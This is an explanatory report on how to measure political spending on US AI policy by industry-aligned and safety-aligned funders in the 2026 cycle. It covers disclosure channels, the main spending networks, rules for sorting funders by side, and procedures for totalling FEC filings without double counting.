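# Measuring Political Spending by the AI Industry and by Safety-Aligned Funders

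## Who pays to influence AI policy, and through which kinds of organisation

AI companies, their investors and people who want stricter rules for AI all spend money to shape American law on the technology. They hire lobbyists, pay for election advertising, and give to nonprofits that campaign for or against regulation. This spending grew quickly ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, and published totals vary widely. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations to AI-linked nonprofits and super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) at more than $180 million by late September. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Both figures can be right, because the first counts donations, including those to groups that mostly stay out of election records, while the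 second counts election spending that super PACs reported to a federal regulator. Interpreting either figure requires some knowledge of the organisations the money passes through, because each kind reports different things to different offices.

Most of the money bears on whether states may regulate advanced AI or a single national law should override their rules, which lawyers call "preemption". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, for example, makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, and a broad preemption law could void it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such plan, a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) still described Congress as unlikely to act on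 AI's larger dangers before the midterms.

Industry-aligned groups get most of their money from AI companies, executives or investors, and want lighter rules or one national law. Safety-aligned groups have backers who want to keep or strengthen AI safety rules. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, funds the safety-aligned side, so a donor's line of work does not determine which side the donor supports.

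### The channels

Lobbying means paying people to press legislators and officials on bills and regulations. The law doesn't limit how much can be spent on it. A company with its own lobbyists, or the outside firm it hires, files a quarterly report with the Senate and the House. The report names the client, lists the issues and gives a single dollar total for all of them. Meta, for example, says it lobbies on data privacy, youth safety and competition as well as AI.

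Federal candidates may accept only limited direct contributions, and none from companies. An individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election. Because the primary and the general election count separately, Inside Political Law (2025) puts the practical limit at $7,000 for the 2025–2026 cycle. A company can still sponsor a political action committee (PAC) that collects money from its staff and gives it to candidates. Anthropic registered one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Each employee may give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). An established PAC of this type may give each candidate up to $5,000 per election, and the public can see who gave and who received the money.

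The large sums go to super PACs, which two 2010 court rulings made possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided they act independently of the candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court then struck down the limits on contributions to groups that do only this kind of independent spending. Hobnob Blog's *From the Congressional Glossary* traces the super PAC to the *SpeechNow.org* decision.

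The "FEC" in both names is the Federal Election Commission, which publishes and polices federal campaign finance reports. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, a super PAC may take unlimited money from people, companies, unions and other committees, but may not give to federal candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs mainly make independent expenditures, which Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026) defines as paying for messages that expressly urge the success or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate. Super PACs must name their donors, but Super Lawyers' *How To Form a Super PAC* notes that a limited liability company can give and the person behind it can stay anonymous.

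A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a tax-exempt advocacy nonprofit. It may lobby and run issue ads, which discuss a policy without calling for anyone's election or defeat. It may also do election work, as long as that is not the majority of what it does. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* sets out the disclosure rules. The nonprofit need not report its donors, and it need not disclose how much it has raised or spent until it files an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If it buys federal campaign ads, it must tell the FEC, and if it gives to a PAC, the PAC must disclose the gift. Political money whose original source stays hidden in this way is called "dark money". Much of these groups' work does not involve candidates. For example, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*,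 reported that Public First Action, a safety-aligned 501(c)(4), announced a $15 million project in July 2026 to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards.

Charities and most think tanks fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They may publish research, brief officials and do a limited amount of lobbying, but they may not support or oppose any candidate. They can also usually keep their donors private. Some companies voluntarily disclose limited information about their ties to outside groups. Meta lists those it worked with in 2025, including the Brookings Institution, the Cato Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, but gives no dollar amounts.

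Funders can influence state races through a separate kind of group, a political organisation under Section 527 of the tax code. It can accept company money where state law allows, and it reports to the IRS, state agencies or both.

| Channel | What the money may do | Does the public see donors' names? | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Press officials on bills and rules, without a ceiling | Yes, the client; a trade association's members mostly not | Senate and House |
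| Gifts to federal candidates | Go directly to a campaign, within limits; no company money | Yes, above $200 | FEC |
| Super PAC | Pay for unlimited election advertising, without coordination | Yes, though the name may be a company or nonprofit | FEC |
| State-level 527 organisation | Help elect or defeat state and local candidates | Yes | IRS, state agencies or both |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Lobby, run issue ads, do some election work | Usually not | IRS yearly; FEC for federal election ads |
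| Charity or think tank | Research, educate, lobby a little; nothing for or against candidates | Usually not | IRS yearly |

Lobbying money and campaign money are recorded separately. Lobbying money pays salaries and fees to influence people already in office, so the spending continues in years without an election. Campaign money is spent to influence who holds office. Adding the two gives a rough measure of effort but misses spending that belongs to neither category, which can be the largest item. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story, cites a count by the watchdog group Issue One that puts Anthropic's lobbying at $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. In February of that year, the company gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million, nearly thirteen times as much. Public First Action did not have to name Anthropic in any federal election report,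 and the gift is known because Anthropic (2026) announced it.

### Where a $10 million gift would show up

Suppose an American investor decides in February 2026 to put $10 million behind a single national AI law.

When an investor hires a lobbying firm, the firm discloses the work in quarterly reports. The report for January through March is public by late April. It names the investor as the client, lists the fees for the quarter, and identifies what the firm lobbied on by a bill number or a phrase such as "artificial intelligence". It does not include the position the lobbyists argued for or the members of Congress they met.

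Contribution limits make it hard for the investor to give the whole sum directly to candidates. Giving the maximum of $7,000 to both major-party candidates in all 470 or so House and Senate races would total about $6.6 million. Each candidate's report would list the gift under the investor's name, so the public could see all of these gifts.

A donor can give a super PAC any amount in a single contribution. The super PAC discloses the donor's name, the date and the amount in its next regular report to the FEC. That report may be weeks or a few months away in an election year, and can be about seven months away in the year before. The super PAC reports its ad spending separately and much sooner, often within a day or two, so outsiders sometimes see the ads well before they can see who paid for them.

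If the investor gives to a 501(c)(4) instead, the public may learn almost nothing about the gift. The nonprofit's 2026 return will show $10 million more in revenue, but the public copy won't name the donor. With the usual extension, the return can arrive as late as November 2027, a year after the election. If the nonprofit gives half the money to a super PAC, the super PAC's FEC report will list $5 million from the nonprofit. The investor still won't be named publicly unless they choose to disclose the gift.

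A charity's return follows the same slow schedule, and the charity could not spend the money on campaign ads. The investor's gift stays undisclosed unless it comes through a private foundation, which must list its grants in its own return.

### The main groups

The big spenders combine several of these channels in a network of committees and nonprofits that share donors and staff and pass money to one another. Their model is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built up a very large fund, punished candidates who favoured regulation it opposed, and rewarded allies in both parties.

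Leading the Future, the largest industry-aligned network, launched in August 2025. In a press release quoted by Fortune (2025), it promised to "oppose policies that stifle innovation". Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna. The Brockmans originally promised $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), but gave half. Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the rest, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

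The lead super PAC collects the money and sends much of it to two others, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The split lets the network tailor its ads to each party's voters, and the ads need not mention AI regulation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad that praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another AI-funded ad in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

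Public First, the main safety-aligned network, started some months later as a counterweight. It has the same party split, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Brad Carson, a former Democratic member of Congress from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican member from Utah, lead those committees. A third super PAC, also called Public First, gives money to both committees. Early in 2026 it sent $740,000 to the Democratic one and $300,000 to the Republican one, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

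The nonprofit plays a much bigger part in this network. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by tech interests, lists Public First Action as the network's parent and Anthropic as its chief funder. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million in two instalments. Announcing the second in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election, a condition its February announcement had not mentioned. The condition covers only Anthropic's own money, and the super PACs have other donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. A nonprofit that can use restricted money for its education work also has more unrestricted money left for elections, and outsiders cannot check how Public First Action keeps the two apart.

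This difference in structure affects every later comparison. Leading the Future's best-known donors gave to a super PAC, so their gifts are in FEC records. Public First's largest known donor gave to a nonprofit. A total that relies on FEC receipts alone will therefore pick up the big cheques on one side and miss the biggest on the other. (It will also miss whatever Build American AI has raised from donors directly, and nobody outside can say how much that is.)

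Meta mostly works at the state level. It names four Section 527 organisations that it uses to support state candidates: American Technology Excellence Project, Forge the Future Project, Making Our Tomorrow, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The first is an umbrella that passes money to Forge the Future, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. TechStory, citing Politico's reading of IRS filings, put Meta's transfer to the umbrella at $45 million in September 2025. A search of only federal election records would miss that money, but ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, a page in a database of 527 organisations, shows the link to Meta.

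Innovation Council Action is harder to classify because it may have spent very little. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House, runs it, and Trump's adviser David Sacks endorsed it. It launched in March 2026 with a plan to spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer searched federal and state records and found no spending, no gifts to federal PACs and no advertising on Meta or Google. The group insisted that reports of its spending and structure were accurate. Because it is a 501(c)(4), the public records available that summer could not show whether it had raised the full $100 million or almost none of it.

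Guardrails Alliance, a safety-aligned super PAC, is much smaller. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it as a $5 million effort by tech workers and unions, launched in June 2026. It opposes candidates who accept the industry's help. In October it set aside $1.2 million for ads against two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez in California. Leading the Future had backed all three (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

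There are also newer, smaller groups. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen started You Can Push Back, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. Tomorrow Together, led by the Democratic strategists Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, attacked six Republicans in the general election. Transformer's spending tracker lists both Guardrails Alliance and the Public First committees as "pro-safety". Gage objects that the label hides a real division, because Public First's main backer is an AI company, while Guardrails Alliance wants to make the AI industry's money a political liability.

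## Deciding whose money counts for each side

Totaling each side's money requires deciding which donors and groups, kinds of money, and months to include, and which policy question separates the two sides. Published totals differ because compilers make these choices differently. Tech Influence Watch, a database run by Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, puts contributions for the 2026 cycle at $408.1 million, but that covers cryptocurrency companies as well as AI companies. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports $44 million, counting only what the two largest AI networks had spent on House and Senate races by the end of June.

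It's easy to misclassify a donation even when the donor and the amount are certain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), like many other news stories, treated Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action as election money. Anthropic later told a reporter that it had barred that use, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. At that point, the three super PACs in Public First Action's network had reported $3.48 million in election spending, and FEC records showed a single $50,000 payment from the nonprofit to one of them. Counting the $20 million as election spending would have overstated the network's election spending almost sixfold.

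Some ads are also hard to classify. Public First Action told New Jersey viewers that the state needs leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer notes that the IRS may not treat the ad as political activity, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

The dates a count covers can change its total just as much. On 30 June 2026, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. Three weeks later the company gave another $20 million, so a count that stops at midyear includes only half of what Anthropic gave. The start date matters too. Campaign Legal Center begins its account of the industry's political spending in late 2024, with gifts to Donald Trump's inauguration, well before either network existed.

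### What the two networks want

The policy question is harder to define because the usual labels, "pro-regulation" and "anti-regulation", don't fit either network well. Both favour some rules, including protections for children online.

New York's RAISE Act shows the problem. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Leading the Future's heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the bill a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". Governor Kathy Hochul then got legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties, bringing it closer to California's law, and signed it in December 2025. Vlasto now cites his network's support for the signed version as evidence that the network doesn't oppose state laws. The network still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, which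 CNBC attributes largely to his push for the tougher version.

Other industry groups split over the same text. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York technology companies, welcomed the match with California as a step away from patchwork policy. American Innovators Network, a lobby for startups, endorsed the law's intent in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but complained that the law added to the patchwork. Bores's co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, praised the law as "nation-leading" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Sorting groups only by whether they support the RAISE Act would put Leading the Future on the same side as the legislators who wrote the bill.

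Views on preemption don't clearly separate the networks either. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". In June 2026, Anthropic similarly told Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). So the networks mostly disagree about what a national law would have to contain before it displaced state laws.

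The bills vary widely. The moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 is at one end. A lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, objected on the group's blog that it would have overridden a very broad category of state law and "replaced it with nothing". The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would also override state laws on the most advanced models, but it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Someone could oppose the moratorium and support the FRONTIER Act without changing sides. Even so, a safety group complained that the earlier House draft did too little about advanced AI's dangers, Roll Call reported.

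It is more useful to compare the networks by whether they prefer the stronger or weaker version of a bill than to decide whether either is "for regulation". On RAISE, Leading the Future preferred the weaker version and spent money to defeat a sponsor of the stronger one, while Public First's committees spent money to elect him.

### Is Anthropic's money industry money?

Anthropic sells AI models, as OpenAI and Google do, and its critics say it should be grouped with them politically too. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry comes to control the agency meant to police it, but according to Fortune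 (2026), Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would shut out startups and freely available models. On Tech Influence Watch, White describes both factions' lobbying as self-serving.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, its chief executive, Amodei (2025), denied wanting to harm startups. He said that California's AI safety law, SB 53, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect startups. The statement also described the company's work with the Trump administration, as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported. When Anthropic announced its February 2026 gift,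 it again argued that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, and added that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". The exemption is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush startups, since the rules can't do much to harm companies they exempt. It is a weaker reply to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules it already follows and its large rivals don't.

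The company has also told prospective shareholders that its politics may cost it money. Its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, warns that the rules it advocates could raise its compliance burdens and "slow our growth relative to competitors". Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the passage but is unpersuaded. Companies face legal liability for what they put in an S-1, so the warning is worth more than a press release. But lawyers write these sections to cover every risk they can think of, and the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects to lose on balance. Lansing's own evidence is the company's choice of bills: it opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed the weaker SB 53 a year later. (That leaves out a step. After amendments to SB 1047, Anthropic wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.)

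In October 2026, critics on the safety side objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico had published. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would override the main state laws on advanced AI, including RAISE and SB 53, let outside evaluators certify themselves, and require the government to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. He judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but thought its provisions on company security were better. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the company would revise the preemption wording and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that offering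 such terms at all was a bad sign.

Sacks complains that Anthropic wants rules strict enough to hurt others, while Hashim thinks it wants rules too loose to stop itself. Both could be true, and spending records can't settle either claim because they show who paid whom, not why. But the total doesn't depend on motive. Anthropic's $40 million went to a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger safeguards, so the gift counts as safety-aligned spending whatever the reason for it. Anthropic's lobbying that autumn should be listed separately, because it promoted a draft bill that safety advocates opposed.

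The opposite mistake is to count other people's money as Anthropic's. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of the company back several organisations that warn about AI. That may help in judging the organisations' independence, but a gift should count as Anthropic's only if the company itself made it, rather than an ally.

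### Companies and investors with wider interests

Campaign Legal Center counts Meta, Google and Nvidia as part of the AI industry, along with Palantir, SpaceX and the large venture capital firms. This is reasonable for a study of who profits from AI, but most of these companies had large political operations before AI law became a political issue, and they still lobby on taxes, privacy and competition. A total that included everything they spend would obscure the spending of groups that work only on AI.

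A total for spending on state AI law should leave out money spent on other AI policies. For example, Public First Action wants export controls on AI chips, which limit where Nvidia can sell. If Nvidia spent money opposing those controls, that would be AI industry spending against the safety-aligned network's programme, but it would have nothing to do with whether states may regulate AI models.

Investors who fund several causes are easier to handle if the compiler classifies each payment rather than each investor. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz has funded both Leading the Future and Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. Citation Needed notes that the two groups share a strategist, but money given to Fairshake still went to a crypto campaign. The same rule applies to Chris Larsen, who made his fortune in crypto and whose group backed Bores. His crypto donations are excluded, and his spending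 for Bores counts as safety-aligned.

### Three sorting rules

Compilers can sort by the funder's business, by the recipient's stated policy, or by the candidates the money supports.

Sorting donors by business is the easiest method to check, since nobody disputes that OpenAI is an AI company, and it doesn't depend on donors' accounts of their own motives. It suits Campaign Legal Center, whose concern is concentrated wealth in elections. But it can't show a conflict between AI companies, and it misclassifies some individual donors. Carson told CNBC that his group had received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. This method would count a Google engineer's gift to a safety campaign as industry money.

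Sorting groups by their stated policy positions is closer to what people are fighting about. But groups describe themselves flatteringly, and they change position, as Leading the Future did when the RAISE Act changed. Someone has to read the statements, date them, and check them against particular bills, and two careful readers may disagree.

Sorting funders by the candidates they support or oppose relies on what they do instead of what they say, and FEC records name the candidate for every independent expenditure. This works well for Bores, where the networks spent money for opposite outcomes, but it can fail badly elsewhere. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needs regulating, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Big spenders also favor likely winners, and that support may buy goodwill without revealing much about policy. Sledge found that only 5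 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The method also can't classify nonprofit money that is never spent on a race.

| Payment | By funder's business | By stated policy | By candidates backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action | AI industry | Safety-aligned | Not counted |
| A Google employee's gift to Public First Action | AI industry | Safety-aligned | Usually untraceable |
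| Leading the Future's spending against Bores | AI industry | Industry-aligned | Industry-aligned |
| Leading the Future's support for Democrats who want AI regulated | AI industry | Industry-aligned | Could land on either side |
| Chris Larsen's spending for Bores | Crypto | Safety-aligned | Safety-aligned |

The comparison should assign money to each side mainly by the funder's stated policy positions. The funder's business is still worth recording in a second column, so that readers who distrust Anthropic can move its money to the industry side and see how the totals change. The candidates a funder supports work better as a check on these assignments, mainly in races where both networks spent.

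### When one total hides two sides

Many published figures count both sides' money as AI industry spending. Terpstra (2026) frames the spending this way in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the headline on Sledge's article describes the two networks as a single lobby that tried to buy the midterms. Readers will naturally assume that all the money supported the same goal.

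Sledge's own figures show how misleading it can be to count both networks' spending as "industry" money. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million attacking him, and about $13 million went to supporting him. So more than two-fifths of the total went to the two networks' fight over one candidate, and most of that came from the side that wanted the stricter law.

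Another problem with Campaign Legal Center's $180 million figure is that the group names Anthropic among the donors and describes the giving as an open effort to elect candidates, although Anthropic's $40 million may not be used for that. Bond and McDaniel (2026) do better in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, which presents the money as evidence of divisions within the industry. A combined total can show how much AI-linked money is entering politics, but not how much is being spent to weaken AI rules.

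### A protocol for sorting

1. Write the policy question in one sentence. For example: "When Congress or a state considers a stronger and a weaker AI safety rule, which does this group work for?"
2. List the groups to include. Beside each, note the bill or statement that puts it on one side, with the date and the version of the bill.
3. Pick one kind of money for each total: election spending, gifts to groups, or lobbying. Check whether the donor restricted the gift.
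4. Set the first and last day, and use the same dates for both sides.
5. Sort each payment by what the recipient campaigns for. Record the original donor's business separately.
6. Put payments that don't fit, such as a large technology company's general lobbying, on an "unsorted" line and give its size.
7. Publish the two sides separately, then redo the sum with the most disputed payment moved or removed. If the conclusion changes, say so next to the figure.

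## Adding up federal election filings without counting money twice

Super PACs report to the FEC on Form 3X, which lists their opening balance, receipts, disbursements and closing balance. The attached Schedule A itemises receipts, Schedule B itemises disbursements, and Schedule E itemises independent expenditures, giving the candidate's name and whether the ad supported or opposed them.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March shows how a single line in a filing can mislead. The committee opened the year with $39.27 million, took in $25.23 million, paid out $13.35 million and closed with $51.14 million. It reported no independent expenditures, although it is the lead committee of the largest AI network. It sent $10 million to Think Big and American Mission, gave $3 million to a state committee called American Mission Florida, and spent about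 $350,000 on consultants, lawyers and insurance. A search for its election ads therefore finds nothing, and its "total disbursements" are mostly money that had not yet bought an ad. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, warns that contributions, cash on hand and spending "aren't additive", because they are the same money at three stages.

### When the reports arrive

In an election year, a super PAC may file monthly or quarterly. Monthly reports are due on the 20th of the following month. The FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* lists that year's quarterly due dates.

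| Report | Period | Due |
|---|---|---|
| April quarterly | 1 January to 31 March | 15 April |
| July quarterly | 1 April to 30 June | 15 July |
| October quarterly | 1 July to 30 September | 15 October |
| Pre-general | 1 to 14 October | 22 October |
| Post-general | 15 October to 23 November | 3 December |
| Year-end | 24 November to 31 December | 31 January 2027 |

Quarterly filers must also file a report before a primary or general election if they spent money on that election and have not yet reported the spending. Every PAC must file a post-general report, even if it was inactive, according to the FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)*.

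Each reporting period starts the day after the previous one ended, so a quarterly report may not cover a full quarter. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, filed a pre-primary report for 1 April to 3 June. Its July report therefore starts on 4 June, and anyone who treats it as the whole second quarter misses the first two months.

Groups must also report independent expenditures on a much faster schedule. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a running list of these filings, a group has 48 hours to disclose spending of $10,000 or more. In the final 20 days of a campaign, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These notices identify the candidate, the vendor and the amount, but not the donors.

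Spending can become public weeks before the donations that funded it. Between 8 and 11 June 2026, four Anthropic employees gave the Public First super PAC a total of $2.15 million, according to the dated list in Citation Needed's *Public First*. On 12 June, the super PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was buying ads for Alex Bores in a New York primary on 23 June. The ad spending became public within a day or so, but the quarterly report naming the donors wasn't due until 15 July, three weeks after the vote. Filing monthly would not have revealed the donors sooner, since the report covering June would have been due on 20 July.

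Building the Future, which supports pro-data-centre candidates and joined Leading the Future's network late, is a more extreme case. It spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, yet Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) still listed its receipts as zero on 1 December. That figure was correct as of 30 September, the last date covered by the receipts data.

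Groups occasionally pay for ads long before they report them. In August, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) disclosed $315,803 of mail and television ads for Daniel Koh, a House candidate in Massachusetts. The payments were dated 27 February, but the ads went out in August. A monthly chart could show this money in February or August, depending on which date the compiler used.

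### The procedure

1. **List the committees by FEC number.** Names are unreliable: the donor list in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) has $12.75 million from "Public First Action Inc" and another $2.65 million from "Public First Action", which are the same nonprofit. Check the list again just before publishing. One made in the summer would have left out Building the Future, which began running ads in mid-October.

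2. **Download Schedule A for each committee.** Keep the contributions and set aside bank interest, which came to $225,222 for Leading the Future in the first quarter. Leave out entries that only explain another entry. In February, A16Z Capital Management, part of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million. Below that gift are two entries of $12.5 million each, attributing it to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Adding all three lines gives $50 million, but the form's own total is $25 million.

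3. **Download Schedule B and mark every payment to a committee on the list.** Don't rely on the form's labels here. Form 3X has a line for transfers to affiliated committees, and Leading the Future entered zero on it. The $10 million for Think Big and American Mission is on the next line, for contributions to other political committees. The $3 million for Florida is lower still, under "other disbursements". It leaves the federal records at that point and should turn up again in Florida's, so a total that combines federal and state money must count it only once.

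4. **Match each transfer at both ends, then remove it from the recipient's receipts.** Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists one transfer to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the $2 million of 12 June. The recipient's records show $4.05 million from Public First. The larger figure is right, because it agrees with the $740,000 that Public First sent early in the year plus the $3.3 million that Axios reported for the second quarter.

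5. **Add up the spending from Schedule E, then add the 24-hour and 48-hour notices for later dates only.** A committee lists the same ads again on Schedule E when it files its next Form 3X, so using both sources for one period counts every ad twice. Prepaid ads carry a similar risk, because the payment can appear first as an operating expense and later as an independent expenditure. Club for Growth Action, a conservative super PAC, labelled one November entry "From Advance Line 21", line 21 being operating expenses.

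6. **Let amendments replace earlier versions.** Committees correct their reports, sometimes after the FEC asks questions. In July the FEC queried Jobs and Democracy PAC's pre-primary report, and the committee answered on 5 August in its *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026). An amended report repeats entries from the original, so adding the two together doubles them. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes software that checks for new filings every six hours and discards superseded versions.

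7. **State the closing date for each committee, and check the cash.** Opening balance plus receipts minus disbursements should equal the closing balance. The news site NOTUS reported that Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025 and gave $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and the nonprofit Build American AI. But the committee began 2026 with $39.27 million, so it can have paid out only about $11 million in 2025. After the two super PACs had their $10 million, there wasn't $5 million left for the nonprofit. That gift must have come from another account or in another period, if the amount is right.

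### Leading the Future's $20 million

In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future transferred $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Leading the Future reported the $20 million as money going out, and the other two committees each reported $10 million coming in.

The network raised little or nothing from new donors that quarter, though adding up the recipients' receipts would give a total of $20 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $75.1 million in contributions to the lead committee for the whole cycle. All of it came from four rounds of $12.5 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. The last of the large gifts is dated 11 February.

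The error grows with each transfer, and there had been two earlier rounds. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists $5 million to each affiliate in December 2025 and another $5 million to each in February 2026. By the end of June, the lead committee had transferred $40 million.

| Committee | Contributions to 30 June 2026 | From Leading the Future | From outside donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.10 million | none | $75.10 million |
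| Think Big | $20.50 million | $20.00 million | $0.50 million |
| American Mission | $20.25 million | $20.00 million | $0.25 million |
| **Sum** | **$115.85 million (wrong)** | **$40.00 million** | **$75.85 million (right)** |

The wrong total is more than 50% higher than the right one. Citation Needed's combined total was $75.8 million in July, which matches the last column. By early December it was $80.8 million, but the increase is not new money. The later total credits Think Big with $5.5 million, including the $5 million transferred in December 2025.

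Spending totals can also count the same money twice. By the end of March, Leading the Future had reported $24.39 million in disbursements, but $20 million of that was transfers to its own affiliates and $3 million was the Florida gift. About $1.4 million paid for the committee's running costs, and none of the money went directly to ads for or against a federal candidate. If its affiliate Think Big later spends $10 million of the transferred money on ads, a sum of all disbursements will count that $10 million twice.

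### The Bores race

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District drew more money from the two networks than any other contest, but published totals differ by millions of dollars. Sledge counts $21.3 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports about $15 million for Bores and more than $8.1 million against him, for a total of about $23 million. Three days after the vote, Fortune (2026) reported $27 million, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

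The spending against him is easy to total because it all came from Think Big, and each entry in a 24-hour or 48-hour notice includes a running total for the race. That total was $1,217,294 in Think Big's notice of 14 February and $6,471,052 in its notice of 10 June. The final figure in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) is $8.16 million, and every other published account is close to it.

The sources disagree about how much Jobs and Democracy PAC spent supporting Bores. Transformer reports $15.03 million, while Citation Needed listed $13.2 million on 22 October, four months after the primary. Subtracting Think Big's $8.16 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13.1 million, so Sledge seems to have used roughly the lower figure. The race had ended, so new advertising can't explain the gap of about $1.8 million, and the compilers must have handled the same filings differently.

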